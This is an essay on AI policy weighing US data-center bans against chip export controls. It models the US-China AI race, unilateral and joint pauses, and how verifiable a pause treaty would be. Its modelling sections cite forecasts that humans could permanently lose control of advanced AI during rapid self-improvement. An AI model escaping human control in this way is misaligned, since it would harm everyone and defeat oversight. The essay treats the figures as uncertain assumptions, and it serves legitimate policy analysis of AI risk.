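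State bans can't include anything like section 4, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. New York can delay a data center in Genesee County, but it can't stop the developer from shipping its chips to Riyadh. This hardly matters while the developer can build in Ohio. But if state bans closed most of the good American sites, companies would have almost as much reason to go abroad as under a national moratorium, and the ordinary chip licenses would be the only restriction on their doing so.

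## What the American lead rests on, and whether China is racing

American developers have roughly ten times as much compute as Chinese developers, but their best models are only about half a year ahead. China may not be behind at all in using AI in factories and robots. A ban on American data centers would directly reduce only the advantage in compute.

### How far ahead the United States is

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) put the American advantage in total compute at about ten to one, close to Parrack's more recent nine to one. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cited a lower ratio of five to one for AI supercomputers, but predicted that the gap would widen because the United States was adding chips much faster.

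The Institute measured those additions in units of the B300, then Nvidia's best AI chip. It projected that in 2026 American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. Three quarters of the American chips would go to buyers in the United States, so without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China. If smugglers took 4% of American chips to China, the share the Institute estimates for 2024, the ratio would be between 11 and 12.

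These are projections from October 2025 rather than counts of delivered chips, and the smuggling estimate is especially uncertain. American production was growing so fast that, at a constant 4% share, smugglers would move more than seven times as much compute in 2026 as in 2024. If they only matched their 2024 total, the ratio would be about 25. The Institute's December update, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), gave a range of 21 to 49 without smuggling. The top of that range assumes that American developers make full use of faster, less precise arithmetic that their newest chips can do and Huawei's can't.

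Most estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives many models the same tasks, then uses the results to estimate how hard each task is and how capable each model is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In the spring, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind.

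Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It also found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months in early 2026. Several of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the countries may have been unusually narrow then. Estimates differ partly because analysts use different methods. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models appear at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores, so an analyst has to match a Chinese model with the American one just above or below it, or fit trend lines to both countries' results.

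Percentages make the gap look much smaller. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These figures can't all be part of one trend, and they depend heavily on how difficult the tests are. On one set of high school mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

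Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, caused similar confusion. It beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, and Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (2026) noted a ranking that put it third in the world. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. Neither result alone settles K3's overall position. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall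 behind* (2026) warned that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

AI use in the two economies is harder to compare. Private investment in AI is much larger in the United States, at $285.9 billion in Stanford's figures, but Caixin Global reports that China leads in robots. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a survey that found China strong in AI for the physical world. Another sign of influence is whose models other people build on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese and American scientists use Chinese open models at similar rates, though American patents almost never mention them.

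Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. Chinese models trail American ones by less than that, probably in large part because of diffusion, the progress a follower makes by copying, buying or stealing what the leader has found. The American lead in months might therefore shrink by less than the loss of compute would suggest.

### Empty racks in Inner Mongolia

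American companies can buy the best chips but struggle to find power, sites and towns that will accept their data centers. Power and sites are easier to find in China, which has several times America's generating capacity and where local officials compete for data centers, but Chinese companies have trouble getting the best chips. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) describes "smooth sailing" for Chinese AI companies.

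The best-known example is Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about four hours' drive from Beijing. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one industrial zone there has signed 109 computing projects worth more than 700 billion yuan (about $100 billion). In August, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reported that the Envision Group had finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility in the city. Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years to 363,000 petaflops in August (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026).

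Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that Shatian, a small town on the coast of Guangdong province, wants to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island by 2030. Adding up such announcements wouldn't give a reliable figure for national spending, because towns competing for the same companies may announce far more than anyone will build, as developers have done in Texas.

The numbers are less impressive when converted into chips. An H100 does about one petaflop of the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used in training. If Xinhua's figure refers to that kind of arithmetic, all of Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s, or 1.4% of what the Institute for Progress expected American chip companies to produce in 2026 alone.

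More than a third of the capacity in Ulanqab's zone is also idle. Companies have installed 720,000 server racks there, but only 460,000 are operating. Some of the idle racks are presumably too new to have tenants, and Chen reports that some experts worry about overbuilding. One would also expect idle racks in a country that can put up buildings faster than it can fill them with chips.

China's chip shortage starts with manufacturing. In 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States and its partners had at least 35 times China's capacity for making advanced processors, after adjusting for quality. Only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips were usable, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's. Memory was an even tighter limit. In 2026, China is expected to make only enough of the fast memory used in AI chips for Huawei to produce the equivalent of 55,000 Nvidia B300s, so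 Huawei has relied on parts it stockpiled from Taiwan and South Korea. Huawei doesn't plan to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200, which dates from 2024, before the end of 2027.

China therefore has little need for more buildings or power, but it would benefit if the chips that American companies couldn't install at home ended up in data centers in Ulanqab.

### Chip rules in 2026

American policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In late 2025, the administration considered letting China buy the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. President Trump decided against it, but the Commerce Department soon moved to allow sales of the older H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials judge applications to export such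 chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calls the new rules a step toward managing the volume of sales, but argues that they don't protect the American advantage in compute.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the number of chips sold to China matters more than the model, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A few hundred thousand H200s would have a much smaller effect than several million. The Institute for Progress expected uncapped sales to reduce the American advantage in new compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mainly on how many H200s China wanted.

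Washington tightened the rules in May, when the Commerce Department confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licenses for advanced chips, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company could still rent American chips in another country's data center. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

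A week later, the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold works out to only about 200 B300s or 760 H100s, based on the processing performance figure in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license.

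It is too early to know how well the rule works. Alexander wrote in 2025 that the bureau responsible for stopping smuggling had about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts considered too little. Tighter controls may also encourage China to adapt. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted toward ways of using less compute after the 2022 controls, and that developers copied Chinese-linked open AI projects much more often around major American policy announcements. They found an association, so the controls may not have caused all of these changes. Alexander doubts that the pressure has made Chinese models more efficient than American ones.

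### Safety rules, chip sales and lost construction

Alexander's essay defends ordinary safety laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require large AI companies to publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He guesses from the budgets of two nonprofits that run such tests that testing would cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that delays and added complexity would bring the total closer to 1%. He allows another 1% for the demands he expects next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. An added cost of 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. In the Institute for Progress scenarios he cites, the American advantage in new compute falls much further, from 31-fold to about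 10-fold with smuggling and to about 2-fold if the United States sells China B30As.

The same scenarios show how much American construction would have to disappear to do the same damage. The ratio falls in proportion to American additions, so the equivalent cut is 1 − (new ratio ÷ old ratio). The table starts from a ratio of 11.7, the Institute's estimate for a year with export bans and some smuggling.

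| Change | New American compute for each unit China adds | Cut in American additions with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 11.4 | 2% |
| Chinese companies rent a tenth of the American chips sold to other countries | 8.4 | 28% |
| B30A sales, cautious scenario | 4.0 | 66% |
| B30A sales, middle scenario | 2.4 | 79% |
| B30A sales, middle scenario, with sales to China reducing supply elsewhere | 1.7 | 85% |
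| All American chipmakers sell heavily to China, with the same limit on supply | 0.9 | 92% |

The rental figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, it suggests that November's rule could matter more than most campaigns against data centers.

Ending smuggling would help the United States by a similarly large amount. The country would again add 31 times as much compute as China, so it could give up 62% of its new compute and still add 11.7 times as much. Each additional B300 smuggled into China lowers the ratio about as much as American companies installing 12 fewer. A 300-megawatt data center like the one proposed in Lysander might hold 96,000 chips, if it had as many per megawatt as Humain's planned expansion in Saudi Arabia. If nobody built it, in Lysander or elsewhere, the ratio would fall about as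 much as if smugglers moved 8,000 more chips to China, or 3% of what the Institute expected them to move in 2026.

Alexander's reasoning therefore applies to scattered local refusals, which probably remove at most a few percent of a year's additions, but not to a strict national moratorium. Removing 80% of American additions would lower the year's ratio to about 2.3, roughly the same as in the middle scenario for B30A sales. Anyone who considers those sales reckless has reason to take seriously the objection that a national moratorium would help China, and a politician who supports selling China advanced chips is poorly placed to raise it. Alexander accuses David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, of this kind of inconsistency because Sacks opposed safety regulation but wanted looser chip controls.

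The comparison leaves out two factors that work in opposite directions. American companies would keep the chips they already had, so their advantage in total compute would fall more slowly than their advantage in new compute. But chips that can't go into American data centers could go elsewhere, including to China. If bans cut American additions by 20%, the ratio would fall to 9.3. If a tenth of the displaced chips then reached China, it would fall to 7.6. Export controls therefore become more important as more American construction is blocked.

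Rohit Krishnan replied to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He accepts most of Alexander's points but thinks the 1–2% estimate counts only the visible costs. Facebook has about 2,000 people in its legal department, or 2.5% of its staff, and Krishnan thinks they slow the company down by far more than 2.5%. Safety rules could similarly deter talented recruits or make AI researchers wait for approvals.

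Krishnan doesn't measure this drag, and it would have to be enormous to matter as much as chip sales. Even if it were 20%, a compute ratio of 11.7 would fall only to 9.7. Still, that ratio may be a poor measure of what worries him. A company that takes 10% longer to do everything loses about a month each year, which is a lot when its lead is six months. This objection applies less to data center bans, which limit researchers' compute but don't add paperwork.

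### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

Alexander thinks China has chosen to be a "fast follower". In his view, its leaders expect to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then they will accept models a year or two behind America's, copy what they can, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. He argues that they wouldn't be so relaxed about that gap if they believed in superintelligence, because whoever built it first could make an advantage in drones irrelevant.

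Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports this with evidence about Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, never mentions superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can). It aims to spread AI through the economy, raise growth and cope with an aging population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which countries adopt over decades, rather than to a weapon that one side gets first. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state program to build AGI would require. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

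The sceptics also argue that so many Americans believe in the race because the idea has been useful to companies that want contracts, looser rules or permission to build. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". A claim that serves a company's interests may still be true, but those interests are a reason to ask for better evidence than the company's word.

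Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba have said they want to build it, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, though Transformer considers the wording noncommittal. Transformer also contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison now understates what Chinese companies could raise, since Z.ai's market value grew from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI.

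Krishnan thinks Alexander relies too heavily on China's disbelief, which he calls "an unstable parameter". The Communist Party has a long record of redirecting huge sums when it sees a strategic opportunity, and an American breakthrough probably wouldn't stay secret for years. China's official plans are evidence of what its leaders thought when they wrote them, but those leaders might quickly change their minds if they saw AI begin to automate its own research.

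China's modest spending could also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's focus on applications suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialized data. Companies that can't get enough compute also have little reason to bet everything on it. If they are holding back mainly because chips are scarce, selling them millions of chips could turn them into the competitors that American politicians already describe.

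China could also reach superintelligence without racing toward it. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier while their government concentrated on factories and robots. If they stay that close, they will have dangerous models soon after American companies do. The sceptics' evidence is a good reason to doubt that China would rush ahead if the United States slowed down, but a weaker reason to expect China to slow down too.

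## A model of slowing alone and slowing together

If the United States paused, how long its lead lasted would depend largely on how much of China's progress comes from copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts this idea into equations and compares three cases: both countries race, one pauses alone, or both pause together. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes about a "leader" and a "follower", but the most important starting numbers are guesses about the United States and China.

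Those guesses come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group thought China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It also gave an example in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating all programming to beating top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control during that time. Gan's percentages are only as reliable as these judgments, and the relationships between the percentages are more useful than any single figure.

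Gan models only those 18 months, which nobody thinks have started yet. Members of the AI Futures Project expect them to start sometime between 2027 and 2030. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its pace. Better AI also speeds up research, and by the end, research runs ten times as fast on the same chips. As a result, half of the total gain in capability comes in the last three months.

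### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The follower in the model advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and it has to finish the journey mostly on its own research. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is

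T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

Here G is the capability gap when the leader halts, δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The ratio u compares the follower's two sources of progress at the halt.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, diffusion closes 13.3% of it a month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month. The follower starts by gaining 16.7 units a month, and at that speed it would close the gap in six months, which is the lead in the usual sense. But its gain falls to about 10 units a month when the gap is 50, and to fewer than 5 when the gap is 10. The first half of the gap takes just under four months to close and the second half takes more than eight, for a total of twelve.

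Gan assumes both the six-month lead and the year it takes to catch up. The calculation shows how much copying those assumptions imply. In this simple version, diffusion has to supply about 80% of the follower's initial progress. If catching up still takes a year, the share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research speeds up over time, gives 81%.

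Nobody has measured that share directly. If the follower copied nothing and kept pace through its own research, it would catch up in six months, which is also what MIRI's researchers estimated for an American pause. The disagreement between six months and twelve is therefore mostly about how much the follower copies.

A leader that slows down without stopping may keep its lead indefinitely. If it moves at a constant speed ν, the gap drifts toward (ν − a) / δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. If ν is at least a, the follower never overtakes, because diffusion vanishes as the gap closes. If ν is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end first. In the example above, a leader moving at 10 units a month would see its lead shrink toward 50 units. The catch-up time would fall from twelve months to about eight, leaving less time for a later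 pause.

In Gan's full model, the leader normally spends 50% of its compute on improving capabilities, but it could cut this to about 0.86% without ever being overtaken. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is so low because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed for the same capability and date, and because diminishing returns make small research budgets productive for their size.

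### What slowing alone does to the risk

In the model, danger comes from using capable AI systems, which adds risk every month, and from training stronger ones, which adds risk with each advance. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of research at the normal rate, 5% of compute, cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two thirds. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

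In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29%, even though the follower keeps going and catches up by the end of the pause. The leader still finishes first because its compute quadruples during the pause, and it restarts at a speed the follower can't match.

Most of the benefit comes from safety research. A 12-month pause in which the leader gives all its compute to customers leaves the risk at 71%. If the leader never slows its capability research but raises safety's share of compute to 25% by taking compute from customers, the risk falls to 57%. This supports asking, as Purser does, what Congress would do with the time a moratorium gained.

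Some domestic limits increase the global risk. The AI Futures Project suggested capping each company's monthly risk, or letting companies do AI research only with models that are at least several months old. It preferred the cap because it slows development late, when models are most dangerous and most useful for safety work. In Gan's simulations, the cap reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and the limit on newer models reduces it to 68%. But if the follower races, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the limit on newer models raises it to 87%. Slowing the leader late gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous levels, with poorer safety knowledge. Holding research to 5% of compute and safety to 25% throughout spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41%.

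All these figures rest on the big assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone, for example because the winner uses its AI to stop or defend against the other country's. Gan also calculates what happens if each country's AI stays dangerous until that country reaches the milestone too.

| Policy | Global risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Global risk if both must finish |
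|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader limits research to 5% and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The second rule weakens both sides of the argument about slowing alone. The unilateral pause now achieves very little, because the follower still goes through the dangerous stage with weak safety knowledge. But the domestic limits that looked harmful no longer raise the global risk, and the rule about older models slightly lowers it. So anyone who cites Gan to show that American restraint is dangerous is also assuming that an American victory would end the danger from China's AI.

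Sharing safety knowledge matters more under this rule. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after a unilateral pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it kept its slower program but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%.

### A building ban in the same equations

In Gan's model, a pause stops research while compute keeps growing. Gan doesn't model a building ban, which would freeze compute while research continues, so the results below come from a new calculation with Gan's equations. The calculation assumes that a national halt freezes the leader's compute at the start of the 18 months, with half of it still going to research, while the follower's compute keeps doubling every six months.

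Research capacity, meaning the pace that a country's compute allows at a given level of capability, normally doubles every 12 months, so its monthly growth rate γ is ln 2 / 12, or 0.0578. Over 18 months it would grow to 2.83 times its starting level. A leader stuck at the starting level has to do the same total amount of research, which takes

(e^(18γ) − 1) / γ = 1.83 / 0.0578 = 31.7 months

The ban therefore delays the final milestone by almost 14 months. If the ban lasted only a year and compute then resumed its normal growth from the frozen level, the leader would reach that milestone after about 25 months, a delay of seven months.

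The follower's own research starts at 13% of the leader's speed at equal capability. That speed has to grow 7.6-fold to match a leader with frozen compute, which takes ln(7.64) / γ, or about 35 months, and by then the leader has finished. If the follower starts at 25%, its speed needs to grow only fourfold and matches the leader's after 24 months. Even after matching the leader's research speed at equal capability, the follower is still behind and has to close the gap before it can overtake.

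The 13% figure is questionable. Gan chose it to fit the guesses about the lead and catch-up time, and with diminishing returns it implies that the follower's research uses the equivalent of only 1.7% of the leader's compute. The estimates that give America about nine times China's compute would put that share at 11% and the follower's research speed at 33%. The table shows how much this difference changes the results. The second and third rows assume weaker copying than Gan does, to keep the follower's initial pace the same.

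| Follower's research speed at the start | Equivalent share of leader's compute | Months until research speeds match | Position when the leader would finish, at 31.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.7% | 35 | Leader about three months ahead |
| 25% | 6.3% | 24 | Almost level |
| 33% | 11% | 19 | Follower already ahead, since about month 28 |

The American lead therefore survives an indefinite freeze with Gan's own numbers, but not with the measured ratio of compute. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because China's chip shortage could keep its compute from doubling every six months. If China's compute doubled once a year, a follower starting at 33% would need 38 months to match the leader's research speed, and the leader would finish first.

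Slowing the leader also slows the follower, as Kokotajlo argues. With Gan's numbers, the follower has covered 36% of the distance to the final milestone after 18 months of racing, but only 18% if the leader's compute is frozen. But the lead at the finish shrinks from about five months to about three.

The freeze's effect on global risk depends on when the danger ends. With safety research continuing at 5% of compute, the freeze reduces the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to about 63%. But if the danger ends when the first country finishes, the global risk rises from 80% to about 86%, because the follower gets much further into the dangerous stage before the leader finishes. If the danger ends only when both countries finish, the global risk falls slightly, from 99% to about 97%. A ban does worse than Gan's pause mainly because it moves no compute into safety research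 and doesn't give the leader a larger stock of chips when the ban ends.

Several omissions could shorten the delay:

- AI companies could take compute away from customers. In Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), customers normally get 45% of it. If research took all of that, the leader would finish in about 23 months instead of 31.7, though the company would have no customers.
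- The most advanced developers could expand even if the national total stayed fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top developers hold a minority of AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding it faster than the rest of the industry. They could presumably rent or buy more from other companies.
- Compute may be growing more slowly than Gan assumes, in which case a ban removes less of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If installed compute followed the same trend and the normal path still took 18 months, a freeze would stretch it to 26.

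The calculation could also underestimate the delay. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which the compute available for experiments limits progress in AI methods, and adding researchers, human or artificial, doesn't help. They measured capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and concluded that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, so would capability, and a complete freeze would eventually almost stop progress. They estimated that the slowdown implied by OpenAI's spending forecasts could delay the arrival of AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time, from 2029 to 2033.

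To test the idea, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods. Task length rose with training compute in a similar way in both families. They don't consider this decisive, and it provides little evidence on the question that matters most here, whether AI researchers could keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. Gan assumes they could, while Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a ban would gain far more time but also put the lead at far greater risk, because the follower's compute would keep growing while the leader stalled.

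The starting date also matters. A ban passed in 2027 might begin years before AI can automate its own development, when human researchers still set much of the pace and the leader has fewer chips. Neither the 31.7 months nor the risk figures apply to that earlier period.

### Why both countries gain from pausing together

If both countries stop improving their AI and continue safety research, the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause is only slightly safer than a pause by the leader alone, with a risk of 27% rather than 29%. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or lose its lead. If the first country to finish ends the danger, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

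Each country would still like to cheat. Gan represents the choice as a game with made-up payoffs, the same for both countries:

| | Other country pauses | Other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In the model, each country values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4. They expect to share that control equally unless one pulls ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half the control), so its expected payoff is 2.7 minus 0.2, or 2.5.

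Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race by 1.5, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from saved costs. But each is better off advancing whatever the other does, so without monitoring they race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a Chinese government could sincerely prefer a joint pause and still refuse to pause first.

Monitoring can change a country's decision to cheat if the other country discovers the cheating early enough to restart. A country caught in time gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and a 32% chance of discovery within that time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. Each country will accept monitoring only if the burden is no more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

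A government would probably find that standard far too lenient, since a follower that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Gan's conditions concern whether the follower would gain from cheating on average, and they assume it calculates the odds correctly. Limiting a cheater's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the pause. With these payoffs, the two countries would race instead.

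### Why an agreement gets weaker with age

During Gan's pause, both countries keep adding chips while their models stay the same. A country that cheats in the second year therefore has much more compute than it would have had in the first, and the other country has less time to notice and respond.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up by cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
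| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

As catch-up time shrinks, countries have less time to respond, so monitors have to detect violations faster, which costs more. When catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs as much as each country gains from cooperating. That happens at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would rather race than pay for monitoring. Plan A's pause is supposed to last much longer than that, five years.

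The estimate that cooperation lasts until month 18.9 depends heavily on invented inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, but if that cost doubles, the countries never agree. If a country needs two months to restart after a discovery, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, which makes the pause more valuable to both, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

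Gan also replaced the invented chances of catastrophe with those from the simulations, 2.3% after a 36-month joint pause and 80% for a race. With these figures, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first a race is so dangerous that a leader who catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so the threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Safety research eventually reduces the danger enough to make the threat believable, but the growth of compute soon makes cooperation unworkable again.

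Gan also assumes that the follower wins its strategic advantage once it passes the leader's frozen models, which may make cheating look more rewarding than it is. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, the leader would reach the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use its better models for a cyberattack or to make threats.

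A lead helps make an agreement enforceable, because the follower has to close the gap before it can benefit from cheating. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the two countries would never agree at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring. This supports the argument for keeping the American lead as a basis for a treaty. A moratorium that let China close much of the gap in compute before negotiations began would leave less time to respond to Chinese cheating.

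But the follower also has to find the deal worthwhile. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less by cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. If the leader expected 45%, it would last until month 25.7. A larger lead could easily raise the leader's expected share, and Gan doesn't combine the two effects, so the model can't be used to find the best size of lead for a treaty.

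Limits on construction are much more useful inside an agreement than before one. The time to respond to cheating shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the follower's compute were frozen too, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months for as long as the pause lasted (again, this is not Gan's calculation). An American construction ban alone wouldn't stop America's time to respond to Chinese cheating from shrinking, because that depends on how fast China's compute grows. But the ban would limit how quickly America could cheat, which might reassure China.

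Negotiators could also plan for an agreement to become stricter. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes limiting AI according to how long a skilled and well-funded cheat would need to reach dangerous capabilities, much as the 2015 nuclear deal tried to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. It recommends a minimum of two to three years, because estimates could be badly wrong and governments are slow to react. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, inspectors would lower the permitted capability level or the number of chips anyone could hold. Countries might have to destroy the weights of models they already had, which would be much harder to negotiate than a freeze.

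*Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every policy may have a breaking point, when methods have improved so much that a dangerous training run needs too few chips for inspectors to find. Gan's model leaves this out. In it, the follower needs more compute to cheat faster, and inspectors are no worse at finding a small project than a large one. Freezing both countries' chips would keep Gan's clock from running down, but an agreement could still fail if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

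## Would China answer American restraint with its own?

In Gan's game, neither country pauses first, because each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. But during the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders sometimes showed restraint first, and the other side sometimes followed. Pause advocates who support an American moratorium hope China would respond similarly.

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version of this idea in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought each superpower saw its own weapons as defensive and the other's as a threat, so neither believed the other's offers. He proposed that one side take a series of small steps on its own. It would announce each step in advance, explain that it was meant to reduce tension, and invite the other side to respond in whatever way it chose. It would then carry out the step on schedule, even if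 the other side had promised nothing, and let the other side verify it. Bigger steps would follow only if the other side responded. No step could weaken the country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and if the other side took advantage, the first would resist firmly.

Psychologists later tried the method in laboratory games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Svenn Lindskold reviewed those experiments in 1978 and found that announcing cooperative moves and then making them usually led to more cooperation. The players had much less to lose than governments do, so the historical cases are better evidence.

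### What happened when one side went first

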